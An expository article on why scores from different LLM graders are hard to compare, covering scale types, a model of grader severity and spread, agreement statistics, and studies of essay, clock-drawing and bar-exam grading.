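# Comparing scores from different LLM graders: severity, scale use, normalisation and calibration

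## What a score from an LLM grader contains

An LLM grader is a large language model that scores, labels or compares pieces of text, most often the outputs of other language models. Much of the literature calls it an LLM judge. AI developers use graders to test new models, benchmark builders use them where no simple answer key exists, and learning software increasingly uses them to mark student essays. Graders cost much less than human readers. But two graders can rank the same outputs in nearly the same order and still give them very different scores.

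### From text to number

An LLM grader receives a prompt containing the output to be graded, a rubric (a written description of what counts as good), instructions and a scale. It returns text that includes a number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reproduces a typical short template, in which the grader rates one response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and writes out its reasoning before the score. The longer prompt in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) includes a separate rubric and requires written feedback followed by an integer from 0 to 4.

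Software then has to turn the reply into data. In *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, replies in JSON, a machine-readable format. A program reads the integer and clips it to the permitted range. If the program cannot read the reply, it leaves the item out of the task's score.

Graders can also pick the better of two responses or check a response against a reference answer. But people average, plot and set thresholds on single-number scores, so most of the problems arise with those scores.

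An LLM grader's score depends on the scale in the prompt as well as on the grader's judgement. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, kept the grader (GPT-5-mini), the responses and the criteria fixed and changed only the scoring range. They converted every score to a 0–100 scale. The average on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 97.4 when the grader had scored from 0 to 5 and 93.3 when it had scored from 0 to 10. So when scores are compared, a "grader" is a model together with its prompt and scale.

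### Ordinal and interval scales

Most grading prompts use a Likert-style rating, which is a choice from a short list of ordered categories, often numbered 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. The familiar survey version runs from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The steps between categories are not necessarily equal. Under a helpfulness rubric, the step from 1 to 2 might separate an irrelevant answer from a relevant one, while the step from 4 to 5 separates a good answer from a slightly better organised one.

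*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) supplied the standard vocabulary for types of scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers carries information, so any relabelling that preserves the order loses nothing. One of the paper's examples is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means that one mineral scratches another but does not show how much harder it is. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales. Their zero points are arbitrary, and a formula of the form $x' = ax + b$ converts one into the other, but a rise of ten degrees is the same change in temperature anywhere on a given scale.

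Averages depend on the size of the steps between categories. Suppose system X gets 3 and 3 on its two answers and system Y gets 2 and 5. Y has the higher mean, 3.5 against 3. If the top three categories are relabelled from 3, 4 and 5 to 5, 6 and 7, their order stays the same, but X now has the higher mean, 5 against 4.5. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, demonstrated inversions of this kind. They also surveyed articles in three psychology journals that mentioned the term "Likert", and found that every one that analysed ordinal data had treated the steps as equal.

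Stevens thought that banning means and standard deviations for ordinal data would do little good, since they often lead to fruitful results, but that they mislead to the extent that the steps between scale points are unequal. With LLM graders, the problem can be worse than unequal steps. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments on a ten-item hate speech survey, and estimated the point at which each rating becomes more likely than the one below it. For the items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, those points were not in ascending order.

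### Two graders, five answers

Suppose two graders, A and B, each score the same five answers from 1 to 10. This is a crossed design, meaning every grader scores every answer.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Answer 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Answer 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Answer 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Answer 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Mean | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Standard deviation | 1.02 | 2.42 |
| Answers scoring 7 or more | 4 | 1 |

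A and B rank the answers in the same order, except that A ties answers 2 and 3. Their scores agree much less. If the cut score, the fixed threshold for passing, is 7, four answers pass under A and one passes under B.

A and B could be assessing the answers in the same way and differ only in how they turn an assessment into a number. Multiplying each of B's scores by 0.42, adding 5.7 and rounding to the nearest whole number gives 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, which are exactly A's scores. A's scores can't be converted back into B's, because A gave answers 2 and 3 the same score of 8, while B gave them 6 and 5.

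### A model of the score

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, wrote down a compact model of a score in order to study what changes when a new version of a grader replaces an old one. It serves equally well for two unrelated graders:

$$s_j(x) = g_j\big(w_j \cdot z(x) + b_j\big)$$

Here $x$ is an output, $s_j(x)$ is the score that grader $j$ gives it, and $z(x)$ is a list of assessments, one for each criterion, such as how sound the argument is and how clear the writing is. The weights $w_j$ set how much each criterion counts, and the dot means "multiply each assessment by its weight and add up". The offset $b_j$ raises or lowers that total by the same amount for every output. The response curve $g_j$ then converts the total into a number on the scale. Before rounding, a higher total always gets a higher score in the model. Rounding to whole numbers can give outputs with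 different totals the same score, which is one way to get A's tie.

We observe only the score. Latent quality is the property that scores should measure, and $w_j \cdot z(x)$ is grader $j$'s own version of it, which is right only if the weights $w_j$ match what the rubric's author intended.

**Severity** is a grader's overall tendency to score lower than a stated reference, and leniency is the opposite. In the model, a more severe grader has a lower $b_j$. Severity is always relative to the reference. B is on average 3 points more severe than A on these five answers, but the table doesn't show whether B is harsh or A is generous, which can only be judged against an outside standard, usually human scores.

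**Spread** is how widely a grader's scores vary over a given set of outputs, measured by their standard deviation. It depends on the steepness of $g_j$ and the size of the weights. These two cannot be distinguished from scores alone, since a grader with doubled weights and offset and a curve half as steep would return identical scores. In practice, severity can also affect spread. If a lenient offset pushes most outputs to the top of the scale, the scores bunch there and the spread shrinks, although the weights and the curve have not changed.

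**Order disagreement** means that two graders rank the same outputs differently, beyond random variation. It comes from graders weighting criteria differently. For example, one answer might score 8 for soundness and 4 for clarity, and another 5 for soundness and 9 for clarity. A grader that weights soundness at 0.8 and clarity at 0.2 gives them totals of 7.2 and 5.8, which puts the first answer ahead. A second grader with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives them 5.2 and 7.8, which puts the second answer ahead.

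Rescaling cannot repair a flip like that. A monotone map is a rescaling that never reverses the order of two scores, and Zhang and Yang prove when such a map can turn one grader's scores into another's. Suppose B's weights are A's weights multiplied by some positive number $c$. Then start from A's score $s$, undo A's response curve, subtract A's offset, multiply by $c$, add B's offset and apply B's curve:

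$$h(s) = g_B\big(c\,(g_A^{-1}(s) - b_A) + b_B\big)$$

If graders A and B give proportional weights to the qualities they score, an increasing function of A's scores can reproduce B's score for every output. If the weights are not proportional, and the outputs vary enough in their mix of strengths, A and B will rank at least one pair of outputs in opposite orders, so no increasing function of A's scores can reproduce B's.

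The recipe also needs the curve $g_j$ to be invertible, which depends on the grader's **resolution**, its ability to give different scores to outputs of different quality. Where $g_j$ is flat, different totals get the same score and can't be told apart afterwards. Resolution is different from spread, since a grader that gives only 2s and 9s has a wide spread but poor resolution. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a milder case of poor resolution, in which one grader uses all five values of a 5-point scale and another effectively uses only 3, 4 and 5.

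The model so far gives the same score every time, and real graders do not. A language model normally generates text by random draws from a list of likely next words, so a second call with the same prompt can end in a different number. A random term covers this, with $r$ standing for the call:

$$s_{jr}(x) = g_j\big(w_j \cdot z(x) + b_j\big) + \varepsilon_{jr}(x)$$

The noise is large enough to change rankings. Zhang and Yang had graders score the same pool of research proposals twice and compared each grader's two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was between 0.68 and 0.82 for four models from the Qwen and Gemma families, but only 0.34 for Mistral-Small 3.1. Two graders whose rankings correlate at 0.7 may therefore differ only because of noise, and only repeated calls to each grader can show whether they do.

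However, noise does not explain most of the differences between graders. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the standard deviation across three graders on the same samples was two to four times larger than that of one grader's scores over ten runs. Averaging over calls reduces $\varepsilon$ but does not change $b_j$. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that one or two calls per student essay already gave reproducible scores, but that repetition did not make the graders as accurate as a second trained human reader on most of the essay sets.

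### Absolute and relative uses

How much this matters depends on how someone uses the score. A relative use, such as having one grader rank ten candidate answers, requires only knowing how the outputs compare with each other. An absolute use depends on the number itself. Cut scores are the clearest example, but trends over time and comparisons between separate studies are also absolute uses.

*A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster-level constructs* (Jorgensen and Jak, 2026) explains the distinction in terms of measurement error. Relative error affects how scores compare with one another, while absolute error also includes anything that raises or lowers all scores together. If every rater scores everything, a rater's severity doesn't change the rank order. If raters score different answers, severity affects the ranking. For example, if grader B gives answer 3 a 5 and grader A gives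 answer 4 a 7, answer 4 ranks higher, even though both graders place it below answer 3 when they score both.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compares a consistently harsh grader to a strict teacher, whose marks are low but whose ranking of the class may still be good. In the study, various graders marked nine models' answers to trivia questions as correct or incorrect. Mistral 7B, a small model, agreed only moderately with humans on individual answers (66 on a chance-corrected scale where humans reached about 96), yet its ranking of the nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.98. This result is encouraging for leaderboards, but it is weaker evidence about ranking individual answers, because each model's rank depended on an average over 400 questions, which hides many individual mistakes.

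A grader's severity affects any use that depends on the absolute score. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini marks answers out of 100, and an answer passes at 50, following the convention of the German state law examination. Whether an answer near 50 passes therefore depends on the grader's severity. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists educational feedback and reward modelling, where scores become a training signal for another model, among the applications that need calibrated absolute judgements. Correlation with human scores does not measure severity. Sunkavalli's graders all correlated with human marks to a similar degree, but their severity differed by up to 219 points on a 1000-point scale.

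Whether scores are comparable therefore depends on how they are used. To rank items with one grader, the weights must suit the purpose and the gaps between scores must exceed the noise. Two graders' rankings are comparable if a monotone map connects their scores, even if their means differ.

With a cut score, the threshold must fall at the same latent quality under both graders, but its number can differ, and so can the rest of the scale. For example, a cut of 7 under A and a cut of 3 under B pass the same four answers.

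Tracking a trend in scores requires constant severity. If a team switches from grader A to grader B halfway through the year, its average drops from 7.6 to 4.6 with no change in the answers. Measuring the size of an improvement, and not only its direction, also requires knowing how large a difference in quality each point represents. Improving from the level of answer 4 to that of answer 2 adds one point under A and three under B.

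Scores from separate studies are even harder to compare, because the studies usually differ in both the graders and the outputs. A system that averages 7.6 in one paper and a system that averages 4.6 in another could have produced the same five answers. Comparing them requires a link between the two graders' scores, usually an anchor set, which is a fixed set of outputs, usually with human scores, that both graders have scored. The anchor set allows calibration, which maps each grader's scores onto an outside reference scale. Normalisation rescales a grader's scores using only that grader's own score distribution, so it needs no shared outputs. However, comparing normalised scores across studies assumes that both studies graded material of similar quality.

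## How much graders differ in severity on the same outputs

Sunkavalli measured how harshly twelve language models marked student essays. The study used a crossed design, in which every grader scores the same outputs, so a gap between two models' average scores can only come from the models and not from differences between the essays.

### Twelve graders, the same essays

The main set was 977 Portuguese practice essays, from a public collection, for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school examination. ENEM essays receive a score from 0 to 200 on each of five competencies, in steps of 40, for a total of 0 to 1000. The human scores came from websites where students submit essays for correction. Every model scored every essay three times with the same rubric prompt. Replies had to be very short, so the models gave their scores without first writing out any reasoning.

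A second set contained 1,400 English essays from four writing tasks in ASAP, a corpus from a 2012 automated scoring competition. Two trained people had scored each essay independently, which lets readers compare the gap between models with the gap between humans. Only eleven models scored the English essays, because the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

Sunkavalli pre-registered the study's hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the main data. This matters because twelve graders form 66 pairs, and searching that many afterwards will turn up some striking contrasts by chance. The study's 110,571 calls cost about 460 dollars.

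The table gives each grader's average difference from the human score on the Portuguese essays and two measures of its agreement with the human scores. A negative difference means the grader was more severe than the humans.

| Grader | Difference from human score (points of 1000) | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | .38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | .33 |
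| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 | .38 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | .49 | .24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | .36 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | .51 | .31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | .51 | .32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | .55 | .36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | .52 | .32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | .35 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | .18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | .25 |

The most lenient and the most severe grader were 219 points apart. That averages about 44 points for each of the five competencies, slightly more than one step on the rubric. The choice of essays hardly affects the gap. When Sunkavalli repeatedly resampled them, the 95% interval for the gap ran from 212 to 226 points. Models from the same family could also be far apart, as Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 were.

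Little is known about the people who marked the practice essays, so the finding that eleven of the twelve models were harsher than "the human standard" is only as reliable as that standard. The comparison between models doesn't depend on that standard, and measuring each model against the panel's average instead left both the order and the 219-point range unchanged.

The English essays have a better human reference. All eleven models gave lower scores than the average of the two trained raters on all four tasks. The gap between the most lenient and the most severe model was between 15% and 33% of the score range, depending on the task, while the two trained raters differed from each other by 1% or less. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the most lenient and most severe of eleven graders will usually be further apart than two graders are. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard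 deviations, and the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained pair's. However, the models had only a condensed scoring guide, and people without the raters' training might also have differed widely.

Differences in severity also appear outside education. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five models score answers from a company's chatbot from 0 to 1 on each of relevance, accuracy and completeness. Every model scored the same question–answer pairs ten times at each of two settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most generous on completeness. The company's data are private and Lau reports most of the results as charts, so the study is better evidence that the models differ in severity than of how much they differ.

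Lau's examples also show that a low score doesn't always come from severity. Both Claude models scored an answer about business tools close to zero because they interpreted the question as asking what the assistant itself could do. The GPT and Gemini models interpreted the question differently and rated the answer highly. In another case, the chatbot explained why it could not produce a requested diagram. Gemini gave this answer full marks for completeness, while a GPT model gave it 0.5 because the answer suggested no alternative. This disagreement looks more like a difference in severity, although it also depends on what "complete" means.

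The reasons models differ in severity are not well understood. One possible cause is the training that shapes a model's character (its dispositions and values). Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that models trained to have different characters scored the same stories differently. The graders favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly, so favouritism probably explains little of the difference. Commercial models also differ in size, training data and much else, so Garg's experiment can't show how much of the gap between them comes from character.

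### What agreement statistics miss

Correlation with human scores gives no sign of these differences: all twelve values in Sunkavalli's table lie between .47 and .56.

Pearson's correlation doesn't detect a constant difference in severity because it uses only each score's distance from its own grader's mean. If a grader takes three points off every score, its mean also falls by three, so every distance stays the same. Rank correlations use only the order of the scores, which a constant offset doesn't change either.

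Graders A and B from the earlier example have a correlation of 0.99, although B's average is three points lower.

Weighted kappa does respond to an offset. It compares the disagreement between two graders on the same outputs with the disagreement that would arise if their scores were paired at random. The usual version squares each difference, so large disagreements count for much more than small ones. For scores $a$ and $b$ it equals

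$$\kappa_w = \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(a,b)}{\mathrm{var}(a) + \mathrm{var}(b) + (\bar a - \bar b)^2}$$

The covariance in the numerator measures how much the two sets of scores rise and fall together. The last term in the denominator is the squared difference between the two means, so an offset between the graders lowers kappa. For A and B, kappa is only 0.31.

But severity is hard to infer from kappa, for three reasons. First, kappa doesn't show which grader is harsher. A copy of grader A has a kappa of 0.68 with A whether it scores everything one point lower or one point higher. Second, the effect of an offset depends on how much the scores vary. B's scores vary more than A's, and a copy of B that is one point more lenient has a kappa of 0.92 with B. Third, kappa also falls when graders disagree about the order of the outputs, so a kappa of 0.68 could equally come from two graders with identical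 means and a correlation of 0.68.

In Sunkavalli's results, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick both had a kappa of .38, although one averaged 30 points above the human scores and the other 40 points below. Claude Opus 4.6 was 92 points more severe than Qwen3 32B but had a higher kappa.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, showed that in the simpler case of pass/fail verdicts, Pearson's correlation, the usual rank correlations and the phi coefficient (a standard measure of association for two-by-two tables) are all the same number. Reporting more than one of them therefore adds no evidence, but reporting unweighted Cohen's kappa does. Kappa equals phi when the grader and the human pass the same share of outputs, and it is closer to zero when they don't.

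At the earlier cut score of 7, four answers pass under A and one passes under B. Phi is 0.25 and kappa is 0.12, and they differ because the pass rates differ. If A is a human and B is an LLM grader, the LLM grader is too strict, because it fails three answers that the human passed. If the roles are reversed, the LLM grader is too lenient. Phi and kappa are the same in both cases, as are accuracy and F1 (another common summary of classification errors), so none of them shows whether the LLM grader is too strict or too lenient.

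Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend publishing the full table of agreements and errors, or at least precision and recall, which distinguish a strict grader from a lenient one. Their proofs cover only binary verdicts. For ratings from 1 to 5, they suggest weighted kappa or another coefficient designed for ordered categories. Given how weighted kappa behaves, evaluators should also report the average signed difference from the human scores.

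### How much of the variation is severity

Because every model scored every essay three times, Sunkavalli could split the variation in the scores into parts. The model behind the split is a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{average} + \text{essay} + \text{grader} + (\text{grader} \times \text{essay}) + \text{repeat}$$

The essay term is how far an essay's average score lies from the overall average. The grader term is how far a grader's average score lies from the overall average, which measures its severity relative to the panel. The grader-by-essay term is what remains after accounting for those two. For example, a model may score one essay much higher than the model's severity and the essay's average would predict. The repeat term is the difference between calls with the same grader and essay.

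| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 13,716 | 56.7% | 117 |
| Grader | 4,048 | 16.7% | 64 |
| Grader by essay | 3,471 | 14.3% | 59 |
| Repeat | 1,877 | 7.8% | 43 |
| Writing task | 836 | 3.5% | 29 |
| Grader by writing task | 245 | 1.0% | 16 |

Differences in severity were the largest source of variation apart from the essays, and more than twice as large as the variation between calls. Sunkavalli chose essays from across the range of human scores. In a less varied sample, differences in severity would account for a larger share of the variation.

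The grader-by-essay part is nearly as large as severity, and subtracting a constant from each grader's scores doesn't change it. It includes disagreement about the order of the essays and differences in spread, since a grader with a wide spread will be relatively generous to good essays and harsh on poor ones. On some tasks, severity did vary with essay quality.

In other settings, severity may not be the main problem. *MÖVE*, a public-sector benchmark, had three models score 200 samples on each of several measures, then calculated one coefficient for agreement on the scores and another for agreement on the ranking. If the graders had differed mainly in severity, they would have agreed much better on the ranking than on the scores. The two coefficients were nearly identical, so where agreement was low, the graders were also ordering the samples differently.

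### What repeated calls can fix

Averaging several calls reduces only the repeat term. With $k$ calls, its variance falls from 1,877 to $1{,}877/k$, so its standard deviation falls from 43 points to 25 with three calls and to about 4 with a hundred.

If someone picks one of these graders at random and calls it once, the score will typically be about 98 points away from what the whole panel would give on average. The table's variances for grader, grader by essay, grader by writing task and repeat add up to 9,641, and the typical distance is the square root of that sum. Averaging unlimited calls to the same grader would remove the repeat variance, but the typical distance would still be 88 points.

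Reliability figures can hide this. A common measure of how reproducible a grader's scores are is

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}/k}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is a variance and the repeat variance is the grader's own. Nothing in the formula refers to severity. Nine of Sunkavalli's twelve graders reached 0.80, the study's target, with a single call, and the other three needed two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the nine, and its scores were on average 189 points below the human ones.

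Accuracy is a harder test. For each English task, Sunkavalli compared the best model's error with the typical error between the two trained raters, using root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses. The model's error was larger on three of the four tasks (0.85 against 0.63, 0.69 against 0.52 and 3.54 against 1.88, in the units of each task's own scale) and slightly smaller on the fourth (2.63 against 2.74).

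Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, has much the same effect as averaging. Setting it to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between calls, depending on the model, but moved no model's average score by more than 9 points out of 1000. Lau also found that temperature affected how stable the scores were but left their averages broadly unchanged.

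Other errors besides severity also persist when grading is repeated. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes graders with test–retest reliability above 0.95 that also had severe position bias, meaning that their choice between two responses depended heavily on which came first in the prompt.

### Severity changes with the prompt

Several of Sunkavalli's tests suggest that a model's severity isn't fixed, and that others therefore can't correct for it by subtracting a single published estimate from the model's scores.

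In the mildest test, Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric in each language, had eleven models score a subset of the essays with the new version, and compared the order of the models from most lenient to most severe under the two wordings. In Portuguese, Kendall's tau between the two orders was .89, which means that about three of the 55 pairs of models swapped places. In English, tau was only .56 (about twelve swapped pairs), well below the .8 that Sunkavalli had set as the standard for a stable order. The size of the differences was more stable. On one English task, the gap between the most lenient and most severe models was 33% of the score range with the original rubric and 26% with the paraphrase. So a user can expect large differences in severity under either wording, but can't be sure which model will be the harshest in English.

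Graders' relative severity can change even more on a different set of essays. On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest. On the English essays, Llama was slightly harsher than Sonnet. Its scores averaged 19% of the score range below the human raters' scores, compared with 18% for Sonnet. Language may explain the change, but the two sets also differ in their scales, rubrics, genres and human raters.

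Sunkavalli isolated one of these differences by changing only the structure of the rubric. The models rescored 125 of the Portuguese essays, giving a single total out of 1000 instead of five separate scores. Depending on the model, severity shifted by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores (roughly 140 points) in one direction and up to 0.41 in the other. These shifts are nearly as big as those between the Portuguese and English sets, which reached 0.84 and 0.42. A model's severity under one form of rubric is therefore a poor guide to its severity under another.

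The other criteria in a prompt also affect a grader's verdicts. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether AI responses broke any of 57 rules, which the researchers had simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour. The models judged 500 scenarios using two kinds of prompt. One contained a single rule, along with any rules needed to interpret it. The other contained all 57 rules and required a verdict on each.

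When models saw the full list of 57 rules instead of a single rule, the rate at which they found violations changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model. Almost all the changes were towards leniency. Many of the largest involved style rules, such as being warm or concise, but serious rules were affected too. In one example from Liao and colleagues, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged this a violation when it saw only the rule against regulated advice, but not when it saw all 57 rules.

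The models judged individual rules more leniently when given the full list. Their overall judgement almost always matched the verdicts they had just given on those rules, so they had not simply lost track of them.

The overall judgement also conflicted more often with the verdicts from single-rule prompts as the number of rules grew, from roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of this rise would occur even if context had no effect on severity, because one "yes" among the single-rule verdicts contradicts an overall "no", and a longer list has more chances to produce one. The change in the verdicts on individual rules is better evidence that context affects severity.

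Compared with a prompt that asked only for an overall judgement, requiring a verdict on every rule reduced the conflicts for three models and increased them for two.

Liao and colleagues have no correct answers to compare with, so the single-rule verdicts may be too harsh, or the full-list verdicts too lenient. Lawyers also read one provision in the light of others, sometimes with good reason. Either way, the same model can be stricter with a short rubric than with a long one, so adding a criterion may change the scores on the existing criteria.

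### Does severity change which grader looks best?

Sunkavalli tested whether correcting for these large differences in severity changes which grader agrees best with humans, and could not show that it does.

Sunkavalli split the Portuguese essays at random into two halves and used one half to estimate each grader's average offset on each competency. Sunkavalli then subtracted those offsets from each grader's scores on the other half, rounded the results to permitted values, and ranked the graders by weighted kappa with and without the correction.

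Sixteen pairs of graders swapped order, but the largest reversal was only 0.029 on the kappa scale. To estimate how large a reversal chance alone could produce, Sunkavalli shuffled the corrections among the graders many times and recorded the largest reversal each time. It was below 0.107 in 95% of the shuffles, so the observed reversals were within the range expected from chance.

Across all the Portuguese essays, the kappas of the twelve graders ran only from .18 to .38, so the test could detect a reversal only if it was more than half as large as that range. The test gives some reassurance that severity doesn't turn a clearly bad grader into a clearly good one, at least for these essays, but it can't reliably order graders with similar kappas. Before correction, the top five graders in the second half were within 0.031 of one another, and Sunkavalli points out that noise largely determines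 the order of graders that close together.

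## How graders use a rating scale differently

If a grader is three points too severe on every output, adding three points to each score corrects it, but most graders' errors are less uniform. Some give nearly everything a high score, some avoid both ends of the scale, and some mostly give the same one or two scores regardless of the output. In the model of a score, the response curve $g_j$ represents these patterns and the offset $b_j$ represents severity.

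Suppose four graders score the same ten answers from 1 to 10 and never disagree about which of two answers is better.

| Use of the scale | Scores, weakest answer to strongest | Mean | Standard deviation | Tied pairs (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 5.5 | 2.87 | 0 |
| Crowded at the top | 4, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10 | 8.0 | 1.79 | 5 |
| Crowded in the middle | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 5.5 | 1.50 | 4 |
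| Two favourite numbers | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 5.5 | 2.50 | 20 |

With the even grader as the reference, the second grader's scores are 2.5 points higher on average, but subtracting 2.5 from each leaves the second-weakest answer 1.5 points too high and the strongest 2.5 points too low. The last two graders already have the same mean as the even grader, so correcting for severity would not change their scores. Adding or subtracting a constant also cannot separate two answers that have the same score.

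### Crowding at the top

Scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale when a grader sees a single response with no reference answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su et al., 2025) tested twelve graders on 5,000 prompts, each with one response that GPT-4 had preferred and one that it had rejected. The graders used a 1–5 scale and a 1–10 scale and scored each response ten times. On the 1–10 scale, the preferred responses often averaged above 8. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained for grading, gave even the rejected responses averages between 7 and 8.

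Some of those high marks may be fair, since a rejected response isn't necessarily bad. Comparing graders on the same material gives better evidence of how they use the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), four models scored candidate solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale, while the scores from two Qwen3 models clustered near 10, more so for the larger model.

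Crowding scores at the top of the scale raises the mean and shrinks the spread. Resolution falls most among the best outputs, which makes it harder to pick the best of several good responses. Random variation also matters more in a narrow range. If nearly all scores lie between 7 and 9, a one-point change covers half the range in use. In the study by Girrbach and colleagues, the most consistent graders repeated their own most common score 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent only 40–50%.

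### Crowding in the middle

Human raters tend to avoid the ends of a scale, which psychologists call central tendency. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, looked for it in LLM ratings of a medical test. Older Americans in a health survey had drawn a clock showing ten past eleven, and human raters had scored the drawings from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers took 100 drawings at each score from 1 to 5 and the 97 available at 0. A grader that agreed with the humans would therefore use all six scores about equally often.

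GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that humans had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that they had scored 5. A common summary statistic, the share of scores within one point of the human score, hides these errors. It was 92% for GPT-5, about the same as for the best image model trained for the task (91%). Adding a point to every GPT-5 score would correct many of the scores for drawings that humans had given a 5, but it would also raise the 57 incorrect 1s to 2s.

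Compression is only part of the explanation. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that humans had scored 4, but to only 22 of those they had scored 5. A response curve that always rises can't produce that result, so GPT-5 and the humans must also disagree about which drawings are the best. Also, no grader can score a 0 drawing too low or a 5 drawing too high, so every error at the ends of the scale is towards the middle. The same limits applied to the trained image model, and 25.6% of its scores erred towards the middle, compared with 34.0% of GPT-5's. That difference is a fairer measure of GPT-5's central tendency than the raw counts, although the image model had the advantage of learning from the survey's own scores.

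Zhang and colleagues then tried two changes to the prompt. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored drawings, five for each score, raised its accuracy on the 5s from 22% to 52%, but on the 0s only from 35% to 41%. They also removed the medical language, which they suspected was making the model cautious, but accuracy on the 5s fell to 5%. GPT-5 made the same kind of errors on a separate set of drawings from Thailand. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern more strongly on the American drawings.

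The harm depends on the cut score. The study counted a score of 3 or less as a sign of impairment, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 3 or less to 72% of the drawings that humans had scored 4 or 5.

Text graders' scores can also cluster in the middle of the scale. In *MAGIC* (2025), Gemma 3 12B scored essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Its scores stayed close to the average, while human raters used the full range.

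### Does severity depend on quality?

A grader that clusters its scores near the middle of the scale is lenient on weak work and harsh on strong work. Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays seem to show this. On average, the models scored 62 points above the humans on the fifth of the essays with the lowest human scores, and 216 points below them on the fifth with the highest.

Much of that difference could be unreal, because human scores contain random error. Suppose half the essays deserve 500 and half deserve 700, and a human marker scores each essay either 100 points too high or 100 points too low, equally often. The human scores are then 400, 600 and 800. The essays scored 800 all deserve 700, and those scored 400 all deserve 500. Compared with the human marker, a perfect grader would therefore look 100 points too harsh on the top-scoring essays and 100 points too lenient on the lowest-scoring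 ones. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which a group picked for its extreme scores is usually less extreme when measured again.

The illusion disappears if you sort the essays by the first rater's scores but compare the grader with a second human rater. In the example, the essays that the first rater scored 800 would average 700 from both the second rater and the perfect grader. The first rater's luck affects which group an essay falls into, but not the second rater's score.

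Sunkavalli ran this check on the four English essay sets, using their two trained raters:

| English essay set | How severity changed as quality rose | Median change across graders |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | All eleven graders became harsher | −0.72 on a 5-point range |
| Set 7 | All eleven graders became harsher | −3.28 on a 12-point range |
| Set 2 | No compression | – |
| Set 8 (long narratives) | The reverse: graders became more lenient | +2.04 on a 25-point range |

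As a further check, Sunkavalli treated the first human rater as a grader. On the two sets with compression, this rater's result went in the opposite direction from the models', so a leftover statistical artefact probably does not explain the models' behaviour.

Compression is real, but it depends on the task, and the Portuguese figures are best read as upper limits. The clock study sorted drawings by the same human scores it used to measure the errors, so regression to the mean probably inflates its raw counts too. Anyone grading essays should therefore test for compression on their own material. Where it exists, a single correction for severity would leave the weakest writers' marks too high and the strongest writers' marks too low.

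### Favourite numbers

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports an extreme case of a grader using only a few points on its scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked answers to the Thai bar exam on a scale with half points. In one set of fifteen scores, it gave only 3.5s and 7.5s. In a larger set of 150, it also gave a handful of 1.5s and 5.5s, and its mean was 5.03, a mark it never gave. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so it had apparently read the answers properly and then sorted them into something close to pass and fail.

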